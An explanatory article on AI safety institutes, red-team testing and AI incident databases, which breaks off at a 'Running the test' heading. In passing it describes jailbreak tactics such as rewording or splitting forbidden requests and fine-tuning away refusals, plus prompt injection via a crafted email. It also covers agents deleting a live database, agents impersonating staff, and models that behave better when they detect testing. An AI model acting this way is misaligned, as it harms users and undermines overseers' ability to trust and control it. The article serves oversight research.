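# AI Safety Institutes as Hosts of Independent Red-Team Tests and AI Incident Databases

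## What AI safety institutes, red-team tests and incident databases are

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom opened the first one in November 2023, and the United States, the European Union, Japan and several other countries followed. The institutes work mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, so they deal mostly with the few companies, called developers, that train them. The best-known developers are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

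The institutes already test AI systems. Many researchers and some officials also want them to keep, or help keep, shared incident databases. These are organised collections of reports, either public or confidential, about events in which an AI system led to harm. Researchers were already proposing both outside testing and shared incident records in 2020, three years before any institute existed.

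Red-team tests and incident databases are both meant to make AI development trustworthy, in the sense that outsiders can check a developer's claims. A company may say that its model refuses dangerous requests, or that nothing has gone wrong since release, but this is weak evidence until someone else can try the requests or read the records.

### The institutes and their names

| Jurisdiction | Present name | Founded | Parent body | Legal powers over developers |
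|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (AISI) | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None; in 2024 the government planned a statutory footing |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | None; works by voluntary agreement |
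| European Union | European AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission | Yes, under the EU's AI Act |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | None |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act |
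| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 (announced) | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | None |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | November 2025 (announced) | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None |

The last column matters most. The EU AI Office is part of a regulator that can demand documents from a developer, evaluate its models and fine it. The other eight depend on developers' consent. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US center's official description of itself, refers to "voluntary agreements" with developers, which a developer can legally decline to sign.

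Some institutes have changed their names, which can confuse anyone reading documents from different years. The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, saying that the new name reflected a focus on crime and national security. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Canada's institute has the same abbreviation). SSTI, a US organisation for innovation policy, reported at the time that the department had also adjusted the center's priorities to make it industry's main point of contact in the government. The center's current tasks extend beyond safety and include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

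The center's latest change, from CAISI to CAISSI by October 2026, had nothing to do with its work. In September President Trump had ordered all executive departments and agencies to replace the term "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order is number 14434, dated 29 September, according to *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page since revised to use the new term. Elsewhere "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, so an American document on "SI incidents", which concerns ordinary AI systems, can sound far more alarming than it is.

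The institutes' international network has also dropped the word "safety" from its name. In *Our First Year*, an account of the UK institute's first twelve months, its director, Ilott, and chief technology officer, Leung, counted ten equivalent bodies in an International Network of AI Safety Institutes. NIST now refers to an International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

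Because the institutes exist to provide an outside check, their independence from politicians matters as well as their independence from developers. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, officials at the US center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

### Three ways to examine a model

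People use "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, sometimes for the same exercise. One model, GLM-5.2, can illustrate the differences. The Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it on their own machines. Both the UK and the US institutes have assessed it.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. For example, the UK AI Security Institute reports on its website that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at cyber operations as frontier closed models (those whose developers do not release the weights) that came out four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. Such a result shows how skilled a model is, but not whether it would agree to help a criminal who asked.

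A red-team test is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or do harm. A red team working on GLM-5.2 would try to get past its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harm. The testers might reword a forbidden request or break it into innocent-looking parts, and because the weights are public, they would also try retraining the model to stop it refusing. They produce a list of demonstrated failures, which depends on who was on the team and how long they had.

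An audit examines the company as much as the model. An auditor of Z.ai would compare its records and procedures with a law, a standard or the company's own published promises. The auditor would check whether staff ran the tests they said they ran and who had the authority to delay the release, and might never use GLM-5.2 itself. Anyone with enough hardware can evaluate or red-team an open-weight model without permission, but an audit of Z.ai requires the company to open its files, either voluntarily or because a law compels it. With a closed model, outsiders need the developer's help even to test a version that is not yet on sale.

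The institutes combine several testing methods. Ilott and Leung describe automated benchmarks that put hundreds of questions to a model for a quick assessment, red-teaming by specialists in a particular threat, and "human uplift studies". In an uplift study, as in a medical trial, researchers compare two groups. One group attempts a potentially harmful task with AI help and the other without it, and the researchers measure how much difference the help made. The UK institute used these methods to evaluate 16 models in its first year. Ilott and Leung add that the results are not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses a model as safe.

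Developers often give the US center models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This makes sense for a capability evaluation, which is meant to measure what a model knows, because a model that refuses to discuss a toxin scores zero on questions about it, however much it knows. A red-team test of the safeguards, however, needs them switched on. A report that a model "passed government testing" therefore means very little if it omits whether the test was of the model's capabilities or its safeguards.

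The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a Prussian tabletop game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American planners used red for the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to probe classified computer systems. The paper argues that the AI field has lost much of the original practice. Military and security red teams question a whole plan, including its assumptions and the people who carry it out, whereas AI red teams mostly look for flaws in a finished model. The field also does not agree on what a red-team exercise should cover or how to judge it.

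This criticism seems to me a little harsh on chatbot exercises, where the model is most of the product, but it applies more strongly to agents. An agent is an AI model given tools and left to carry out a task over many steps. Whether it does damage depends on its permissions, the network it runs in and who is watching it, and a test of the model alone covers none of these.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

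The AI Incident Database is a public collection to which anyone can submit reports. In a presentation on the database, its makers explained that they chose the word "incidents" because "accidents" and "malfunctions" leave out intentional harm, "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" are not events, and "crashes" and "recalls" are too specific.

Agreeing on the word has proved easier than agreeing on its meaning. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, spent more than 18 months on a definition, which *Name it to tame it* sets out. An "AI incident" is an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm of one of four kinds:

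- injury to people or damage to their health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An "AI hazard", for the OECD, is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines hazards and incidents differently. It follows the industrial safety literature, in which a hazard is a condition of the system rather than an event. Its "incidents" include both harm events and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

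Suppose a company gives an AI agent permission to delete records in its live customer database, though the agent's work does not require it. Wei and Heim would call that permission a hazard. If the agent issues a command to delete everything and an engineer happens to notice and cancels it, that is a near miss. If nobody notices and the records are lost, it is a harm event. Wei and Heim would enter both the near miss and the harm event in an incident database. Under the OECD's definitions, only the loss of the records is an incident, and the cancelled deletion is a hazard.

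So two databases can cover the same year and the same companies and have very different totals, yet both be right. Definitions also differ on whether attacks on AI systems count as incidents. Wei and Heim leave out security incidents, in which an outsider compromises the AI system itself, while NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) includes attacks on AI systems along with misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) adds the "control incident", which it defines, without mentioning harm, as an agent's uninstructed actions breaching its operator's limits.

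Near misses are worth collecting because they let a company fix a problem before it does harm. A deletion that someone cancels in time, for example, has the same cause as one that goes through. But near misses have no victims to complain and give newspapers nothing to report, so an outside database will rarely include one unless the company volunteers it.

### Why tests and incident records need each other

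Suppose a tester runs a model on a task *n* times, with each run independent, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester can reasonably rule out any rate that would make this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This 95% upper bound on the failure rate is called the rule of three.

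With 122 clean runs, the bound is 3/122, or about 2.5%. A model that fails once in every fifty tasks would still produce 122 clean runs about 8% of the time, and a company that gave it a million tasks would have about 20,000 failures.

Rarer failures are harder to catch in testing. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs has about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 test runs (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ is 9.5%), so about nine in ten test campaigns of that size would miss it. In a million real uses, it would occur 100 times on average. To have a 95% chance of seeing it before release, the tester would need about 30,000 runs, which is feasible for short questions but very expensive for an agent that takes hours per run.

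These figures overstate how well testing works, because they assume that test runs are a fair sample of real use, which they often are not. Users bring tasks that no tester thought of, and attackers search for inputs that work. A model may also be able to detect that it is being tested. If it then behaves better, extra runs of the same test only give a more precise estimate of its behaviour under test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists evaluations that still work on such models among the urgent problems.

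Red-teaming partly avoids the sampling problem by searching for failures deliberately. A skilled team may find a one-in-10,000 failure in an afternoon. But because its attempts are not a random sample of normal use, the team cannot tell how often ordinary users would encounter the failure, and it cannot apply the rule of three if it finds nothing.

Real use puts a model through many more trials than testing does. A popular model is used a million times in well under a day, on tasks nobody designed as tests. Wei and Heim make a related argument from accident theory, which holds that serious failures in sufficiently complex systems are bound to happen eventually. They also point out that new abilities can come to light only after release. They list cases including a system that accidentally deleted a company's code and a $25.6 million fraud.

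Incident records have their own defects, however. A database may hold many failures where a tester sees few, but its keepers, unlike the tester, seldom know how many uses produced those failures or what share of failures anyone reported. Ten reports might be all the failures there were, or a tenth of them. Mature systems can do better. A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that American aviation's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, with at least ten smaller systems adding to the main one. I know of no comparable estimate for AI.

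Incident reports and red-team tests are much stronger evidence together. Suppose users report that an agent deletes files after a certain kind of error message. Testers can recreate that situation, and they might find that the agent deletes files in one run out of five. After the developer makes a fix, 14 runs in a row without a deletion would be decent evidence that the fix reduced the problem, because the probability of that happening at the old rate is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. Without the reports, the testers would have needed tens of thousands of runs to find the behaviour at all.

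Red-team tests also help companies find incidents, because a failure found before release shows them what to look for in their logs afterwards. For some harms, the first incident report would come too late, so governments need to learn from an evaluation whether a model can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon.

Casper and Mindermann observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so not every incident is a rare event that good tests missed. Records of these preventable incidents are useful because they show which developers or users failed to apply an available remedy, and no further testing is needed to see what they should have done.

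An institute that did both jobs could run this loop itself, since it has testers and, in several countries, access to models before release. Few institutions have brought the parts of this loop together yet. Wei and Heim note that independent public databases often lack the details needed to learn from incidents, and that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society rather than from developers or governments. Several of the six tasks that NIST lists for the US center concern evaluations, but none is to record incidents.

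## Proposals and public incident databases, from 2020

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) recommended both outside testing and the sharing of incident records. The report had 59 authors from universities, think tanks and companies. At least two of the five lead authors worked at OpenAI, so AI developers' staff helped write the recommendations. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield et al., 2021) condensed and updated the report for *Science*.

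By 2019 more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI, but outsiders had little way to tell whether any of them followed their principles. Brundage and colleagues compared AI with air travel. Airline passengers rely on the laws, institutions and technologies that support safety rather than on the manufacturer's publicity about it, and AI had few equivalents.

### Shared red teams

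In 2021 most AI red teams worked inside large companies and government laboratories. Brundage and colleagues saw advantages in an in-house team, which knows the system well and can see confidential material. But the team's employer decides what it may examine and whether anyone else sees the results. Brundage and colleagues also thought that people who had not built a system could more easily think like an attacker.

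In-house teams also duplicate work. Five developers may each pay a team to find the same weakness, while a small company without a team may never find it. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggested experimenting with a professional community of red-teamers drawn from several organisations. Its members would learn which attacks work on many systems, and developers would split the cost. Brundage and colleagues left open how such a group would handle trade secrets. They also warned that if everyone tested in the same way, developers could feel safe only because nobody had tried anything else. An institute that tests every frontier model with the same methods creates the same risk.

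Avin and colleagues went further and suggested that an independent third party could do the red-teaming. One reason was that developers that pool their findings directly may break antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may tell one another. An outside team can work for each developer separately and carry its general expertise from one to the next.

### The cost of going first

Incident sharing has a different difficulty, which Avin and colleagues called a "classic collective action problem". A company that discloses a failure bears the embarrassment alone, while its competitors can learn from the failure.

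Suppose five developers each have one failure to disclose. A developer that discloses loses 3 units of reputation and saves each of the other four 1 unit, because they avoid the same mistake. If all five disclose, each loses 3 and gains 4, so everyone is better off by 1. But whatever the others do, each developer is better off by 3 if it keeps quiet, so without some further arrangement nobody discloses.

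One remedy is to reduce what a developer loses by reporting. Avin and colleagues proposed that, until the law required reports, developers could disclose anonymously to a trusted third party. In the example, perfect anonymity would reduce the loss from 3 to zero, but the developer would still have no positive reason to report, because the benefit of its report goes to others. Anonymity is also hard to achieve when only a handful of companies train frontier models, since a description of the failure may identify the one responsible.

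Brundage and colleagues had already described what a host would need. A neutral third party would sign a non-disclosure agreement with each company, collect its private reports and remove the identifying details. That party or another organisation would run an encrypted online platform, and researchers would study the records for patterns. Someone would also have to publicise the database so that people would contribute to it and use it. Brundage and colleagues conceded that regular sharing could show that a company finds and admits failures, but not that it admits all of them.

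Neither group argued directly against a government host, and both expected governments to take part eventually. Brundage and colleagues listed audits by government agencies as one possible form of outside scrutiny, and they hoped that experience with voluntary sharing would inform any later reporting law. But their conditions for a host are awkward for a government to meet. A company will hesitate to disclose a failure to a body that can punish it or might have to pass the report to an agency that can. They also noted that AI development is global while much of the relevant regulation is national, and a company may not want to confide in a foreign government at all.

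Most of today's institutes have no power to punish developers, which partly answers this objection, but they belong to governments that do.

### The AI Incident Database

The first large collection, the AI Incident Database, drew on public sources rather than confidential reports from companies. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil-society groups, was already building the database in 2020, when Sean McGregor published a paper describing it. Volunteers and contractors gathered the cases by hand. A separate organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs the database.

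Anyone can submit a report, but few people do. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, about 40 each, and the rest from anonymous ones. Most submissions were news articles, with some academic papers, court filings and social media posts. Most named contributors sent in articles they came across rather than searching systematically, so the database's coverage depends heavily on what about a hundred people happen to read.

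Human editors then decide what to include. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out five questions for them:

- Is there a specific event?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did that system help to cause the event?
- Was there harm, or a credible near harm?
- Is the evidence adequate?

The third question is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If so, editors exclude the event, as when a company's AI project exposes employee data because someone misconfigured ordinary access controls. Editors record allegations without investigating whether they are true.

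In the AI Incident Database, an article is a "report" and the event behind it is an "incident". Ten articles about a crash, and the lawsuit that follows, all go under one incident number. A coordinated campaign can also be a single incident. In November 2026, for example, the database listed a Taiwanese romance scam that had allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people as Incident 1824. The scam adds one to the total, as does Incident 1825, in which an autonomous bus hit a stone wall in Japan without injuring anyone.

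The editors define a near harm more narrowly than a near miss is defined in industrial safety. In one of Atherton and McGregor's examples, an incident counts if a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the incident usually does not count, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The editors also normally exclude failures that stay inside testing. These rules keep out trivial malfunctions but also discard evidence about which safeguards work.

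For each incident, editors record a date, a description of about 500 characters, the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use), the harmed parties and the systems involved. The database also hosts several classification schemes, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that none covered every incident. Anyone comparing causes across the whole collection must therefore do much of the classifying themselves.

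### Other public collections

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts public submissions, and its curators work by hand. Its scope is broader than that of the AI Incident Database because it includes controversies as well as incidents. According to *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 comparison of three collections, AIAAIC records the year, country, sector and operator, but gives less detail about dates and responsible parties than the AI Incident Database.

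AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, belongs to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. It collects weaknesses rather than events, so an entry need not involve any harm. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) distinguished AVID, which assessed open-source models, from the older AI Incident Database, which collected news stories. AVID is therefore closer to a store of red-team findings than the AI Incident Database is.

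The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is the largest and most automated of the collections. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. Published entries include an AI-generated explanation of the classification. In the first half of 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. By November the OECD website showed about 18,935 incidents and hazards combined.

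Much of this difference comes from the method. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a month later can become a second incident. It also picks up general articles about a type of harm. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 77 matching entries, but three individual cases after removing duplicates and general articles.

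The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs an AI Incident Tracker that takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so adding the two totals would count the same incidents twice. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how language models read the database's reports and classify them under five schemes, which cover matters such as the cause, the type of risk and the severity of ten kinds of harm. Because nobody reviews each classification by hand, MIT ran a pilot study comparing eight models with expert reviewers.

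| Collection | Who submits | Who edits | What counts as one entry | Main fields | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Human editors | An event, however many articles describe it | Date, description, developer, deployer, harmed parties, systems | 1,460 incidents (first half of the year) |
| AIAAIC | Anyone | Human curators | An incident or controversy | Year, country, sector, operator, harm | No figure found |
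| AVID | Anyone, by form | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | A vulnerability or hazard | 13 to 19 fields on its form, including the domain of the flaw | No figure found |
| OECD monitor | Nobody; a news service supplies articles | Language models | A cluster of articles about one event | Harm, severity, people affected, place | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November) |
| MIT tracker | Nobody; it reuses AI Incident Database reports | Language models | An AI Incident Database incident | Cause, type of risk, severity of harm | Same incidents as the AI Incident Database |

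The OECD has also proposed a common framework for incident reports, but the five collections still use different units, so nobody can simply add up their totals.

### Twelve forms for reporting a flaw

Someone who discovers a problem with an AI system before the press does must find the right form to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 reporting systems belonging to developers, cybersecurity bodies and public databases, including AIAAIC, AVID, the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor. They compared what each system accepted, which fields it had and what happened to a report after it was submitted. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, some of whom tried early versions of a new form on real flaws they had found.

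They found that the systems had little in common. The shortest form, one of OpenAI's, had 7 fields, while the form for ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. Many researchers did not know that the developers' channels existed. Most forms asked for a model's name but had no standard field for its version or the product through which the reporter had used it, although developers need both to reproduce a fault. Only the AI Incident Database's form gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, which a reporter may break the law by attaching, even with good intentions.

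Recipients seldom passed reports on. This matters most when a flaw affects many models, because the person who finds it has to notify each developer separately. Of the four public databases in the survey, only the OECD's provided for coordination with other organisations.

Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. One of them, the AI Incident Database, lets submitters withhold their own names, but the public record names the developer. The 2020 proposal by Brundage and colleagues was meant to hide the developer's identity so that developers themselves would be willing to report.

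Longpre and colleagues designed a single form, FLARE-AI, to send reports to the existing systems. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead of continuing the normal process. The other two answers determine which further questions appear, up to about 30 fields, six of them compulsory. The software then produces a machine-readable report, and the reporter chooses which developers, databases and security agencies receive it. The system keeps no copy by default.

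This would save reporters a good deal of repeated work. The team has tested the form's usability, but not whether it would produce more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI also does not change developers' incentives. It helps outsiders report a flaw to a company, but does nothing to make the company tell anyone else.

### What press reports cannot show

News-based incident counts are often presented as trends. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, used the AI Incident Database to show that reported incidents rose by 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. These figures are correct as counts of reports, but they do not show that AI became more dangerous.

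The number of recorded incidents is roughly the product of three quantities: how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely a harm is to reach the database. If use doubles and the other two stay the same, the count doubles even though each use is as safe as before. Growing interest from journalists can also raise the count, even if use doesn't change.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these quantities for chatbot conversations in the United States in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They then used company figures, surveys and web traffic to estimate that there were 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million of these conversations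 in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

On these estimates, harmful conversations rose by about two thirds, while the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. Judging by the entries alone, chatbots would have seemed to be getting worse rapidly. The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures about its own users and models to every other chatbot. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers gave only a 59% probability that use was growing while the risk per conversation fell. It is harder to dispute that a dozen entries stood for something like millions of conversations, almost none of which anyone would report to a newspaper.

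According to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident has to pass six stages to enter a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record, and pass the record to somebody who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. Because losses compound across stages, only 26% of cases would enter the database if 80% survived each stage (0.8⁶), and fewer than 2% would if 50% did.

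Some incidents are also more likely to be missed than others. A shocking chatbot reply to an English-speaking user in the United States is very likely to be recorded. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English is less likely to be recorded, even if it harms far more people, because no single victim may be able to see the pattern. Counts by country or type of harm therefore partly measure where journalists work and what they find interesting.

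Editors' habits also distort the counts. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 108 new incident numbers in the AI Incident Database for the three months to January 2026. For the three months to July, Atherton reported 148, or 37% more, but that batch included older stories that editors had just worked through, among them a concentrated set from Kosovo. An incident can enter the database long after it happened.

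These collections miss most events inside developers. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of 9,705 news articles from three incident datasets, acknowledges that such a corpus contains only what organisations choose to announce or what courts, regulators and journalists uncover. Sidhu and colleagues add that AI, unlike mature high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses.

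Companies also miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An institute with access to every developer's logs would still need reports from users.

### Agents and missing causes

When an AI agent fails, a record of who was harmed leaves out most of what a tester would want to know. Two agents can delete the same files for different reasons. One may have followed malicious instructions hidden in a web page, while the other may have misunderstood its task and had more permissions than it needed. To prevent a repeat, an engineer must know what triggered the incident, which tools the agent could use, how independently it was acting and which safeguards failed.

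*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compared the fields of existing collections with this in mind. The AI Incident Database covered some of these matters, but only through optional classification schemes. AIAAIC, the OECD monitor and the MIT tracker had no explicit fields for the combination. A description might mention that an agent had access to a live database, but nobody could search for all the incidents where an agent had such access.

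The team built its own registry by searching 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the existing databases. They found 602 candidates and had 487 after merging duplicates. Every record needs a source and a supporting quotation. The registry also separates harm from demonstrations of what could go wrong. A coding agent at the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, which counts as harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, which counts as a demonstration because no customer is known to have been harmed.

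This distinction greatly affects the figures. Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involved actual harm. But 285 records came from security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, and only five of those involved harm, so the overall percentage depends mostly on how much security researchers publish. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 24% involved harm, and excluding one prolific research website raised that share to 31%. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail.

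The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. It holds 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of them harmful. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every case involved an attacker planting instructions for the agent to find. An agent could pass them all and still delete a customer's database without an attacker. Red teams need this use of incident records most, since it shows them a kind of failure they have not been looking for.

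The registry has weaknesses beyond its sources. The team's employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that the team discloses. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's answers, so there is no independent measure of how reliable the labels are.

Better fields also cannot record facts that nobody has published. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources did not show how the safeguards had performed, and the field for the agent's access to tools was "unknown" in all 487. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that public databases mostly contain high-level information, which is enough to identify broad trends, while the developer holds the documentation and system access needed to diagnose a fault.

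Even the victim of an incident may not know which model was responsible. In October 2026, agents run by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated Epoch staff (Incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database). Epoch published its own account but did not name a model or developer because it could not verify which ones were involved.

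## Testing under voluntary agreements, 2023 to July 2026

Outside the EU, an institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Companies first promised to accept outside testing in July 2023, when seven of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple signed in July 2024. The signatories promised to have both staff and outsiders red-team their models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and with one another.

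The White House created no mechanism for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only about five months before the cutoff.

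A company that had done the work but published nothing about it scored zero, so the scores measure public evidence rather than conduct. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with governments, because they had signed agreements that gave the US institute access to their models. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium the institute had set up, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that any of them used it to give the government non-public information.

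### From promises to agreements

Meanwhile, the UK government had been hiring people who could do the testing. In June 2023 the department responsible for AI employed one AI researcher, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, 11 countries and the leading developers agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. By May 2024 the UK institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested at least one frontier model before its release. Its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

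The US institute signed its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which states what both sides intend to do but is usually not binding like a contract. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their release. It would then work closely with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to the developers.

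After the change of administration, the US center renegotiated its agreements to fit new instructions from the commerce secretary and the government's AI action plan. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda. The announcement came a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. Those reports may have made the agreements more attractive, because companies that might soon face compulsory checks have a good reason to show that voluntary ones work.

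### Preparing a test

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute tested models in its first year. The institute cannot test everything, so it chooses models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It judges this partly by the computing power used in training, which tends to predict a model's general ability. The institute acknowledges that this method could miss a dangerous model that is not at the frontier.

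They then decide which dangers to test for. In the first year these were:

- misuse, mainly in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks
- effects on society, such as manipulation of people's beliefs
- the ability to act autonomously in ways that limit human oversight
- the strength of the safeguards

For each danger, the staff work out a "risk model", an account of who might cause the harm and what the AI would contribute. If they are worried about an inexperienced criminal, they may copy prompts from recordings of inexperienced users, because a prompt full of expert vocabulary would make a poor test. When a harm is too dangerous to attempt even in a laboratory, the testers set a safer task that needs similar skills and ask specialists whether it is a fair substitute.

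Staff do most of the writing before the model arrives. They document the tasks, scoring and planned comparisons, and even draft the report of results, because the developer may be about to release the model, leaving little time later. They call this preregistration, a term from medical and psychological research. Preregistration also makes it harder for testers to drop an inconvenient measurement afterwards. Staff leave the final prompts and settings open because these have to suit the particular model.

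The institute and the developer also have to agree on access. UK AISI wants both the version the public will get and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers use the public version to test safeguards and the helpful-only version to measure abilities. They also want to turn individual filters on and off, and to fine-tune the model by training it further on a particular kind of task. Without fine-tuning, they may underestimate what a determined user could make the model do.

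The institute does not always get all of this. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says its testers reach models through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model, and often have no access to fine-tuning. But for cyber tests, UK AISI can have the developers' filters switched off. The US agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters for weapons research because a good test question may itself be secret. NIST convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several parts of government who may take part in the tests and give regular feedback.

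Developers do not want competitors to learn about unreleased models, so the UK institute gives each main company and each pre-release test a code name, restricts information to named lists of staff, and regularly hires people to try to break into its systems. The institute also asks developers to guarantee that they will not record its test questions, because a developer that trained on them could raise its scores without changing much else. The institute was still working out how much of its method to reveal, and how to tell a company about a finding that affects national security.

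Agent tests can also require a lot of computing power. In one UK experiment, a cyber agent could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. At that limit, ten attempts at each of 40 tasks could use up to a billion tokens.

### Running the test

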